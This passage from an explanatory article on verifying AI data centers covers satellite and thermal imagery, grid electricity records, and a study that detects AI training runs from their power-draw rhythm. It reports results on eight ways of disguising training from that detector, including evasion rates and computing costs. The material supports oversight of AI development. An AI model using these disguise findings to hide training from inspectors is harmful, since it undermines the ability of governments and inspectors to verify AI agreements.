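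A Federation of American Scientists study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. It found that company announcements about two large sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, did not always match the construction visible in satellite images. Such images work well for checks like this, where the analyst already knows where to look.

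Epoch AI usually works this way too. It finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and other public sources, then looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A secret site would have no announcement to start from. Construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Construction could be spotted during those 20 months, but electricity statistics cannot register a data center until it starts using power.

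Estimating power from photographs can still go badly wrong. When Epoch AI first examined a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, its method gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a single building because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings that hold tens of thousands of AI chips have no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

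Thermal images can show whether a suspected site is running. SatVu, a British company, sells images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, compared with 100 meters for the thermal images from Landsat 8. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu can take them by day or night and hopes a future group of satellites will pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared light, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises monitoring "regardless of weather". Warmth alone doesn't show what a building contains. A steady temperature throughout the day suggests a data center more strongly, as Scher and Thiergart note, though some factories would show the same pattern.

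### What better electricity data would add

More detailed electricity data would be much more useful than the published totals. Monthly figures for each province and industry would help analysts decide where to look. With records for individual customers, they could list every site that draws more than 10 MW around the clock and compare the list with known factories and data centers. Any unmatched site would be worth photographing or inspecting. Koopmanschap and Barten's long list of similar customers would be less of an obstacle, because investigators can identify a smelter or a paper mill by visiting it.

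China's state grid companies have these records, and its government could order them to share the data. A foreign government could get them only through an agreement or espionage, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Under an agreement, inspectors would also need to check that the records were complete, for example by placing their own meters at substations and comparing the readings with the total electricity billed to customers. A site with its own power plant would still be missing from both the readings and the bills.

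At a known data center, a fast power meter could help show what the computers are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training from its regular power cycle. During training, chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating the cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no such regular cycle. The timing of the cycle drifts during a real training run, so the researchers adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone as its pitch changes.

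In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other workloads. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, or more than 5 million in October, whereas a monthly statistic provides only one number. The researchers also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, that disguise also increased the computing needed for the same training result by 93 to 267 percent.

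Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they warn that other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. If the method works in practice, it could reveal forbidden training at a site that a government has declared as something else. But the meter must measure that site's own power supply, so inspectors would first need to find the site by other means and get access to it.
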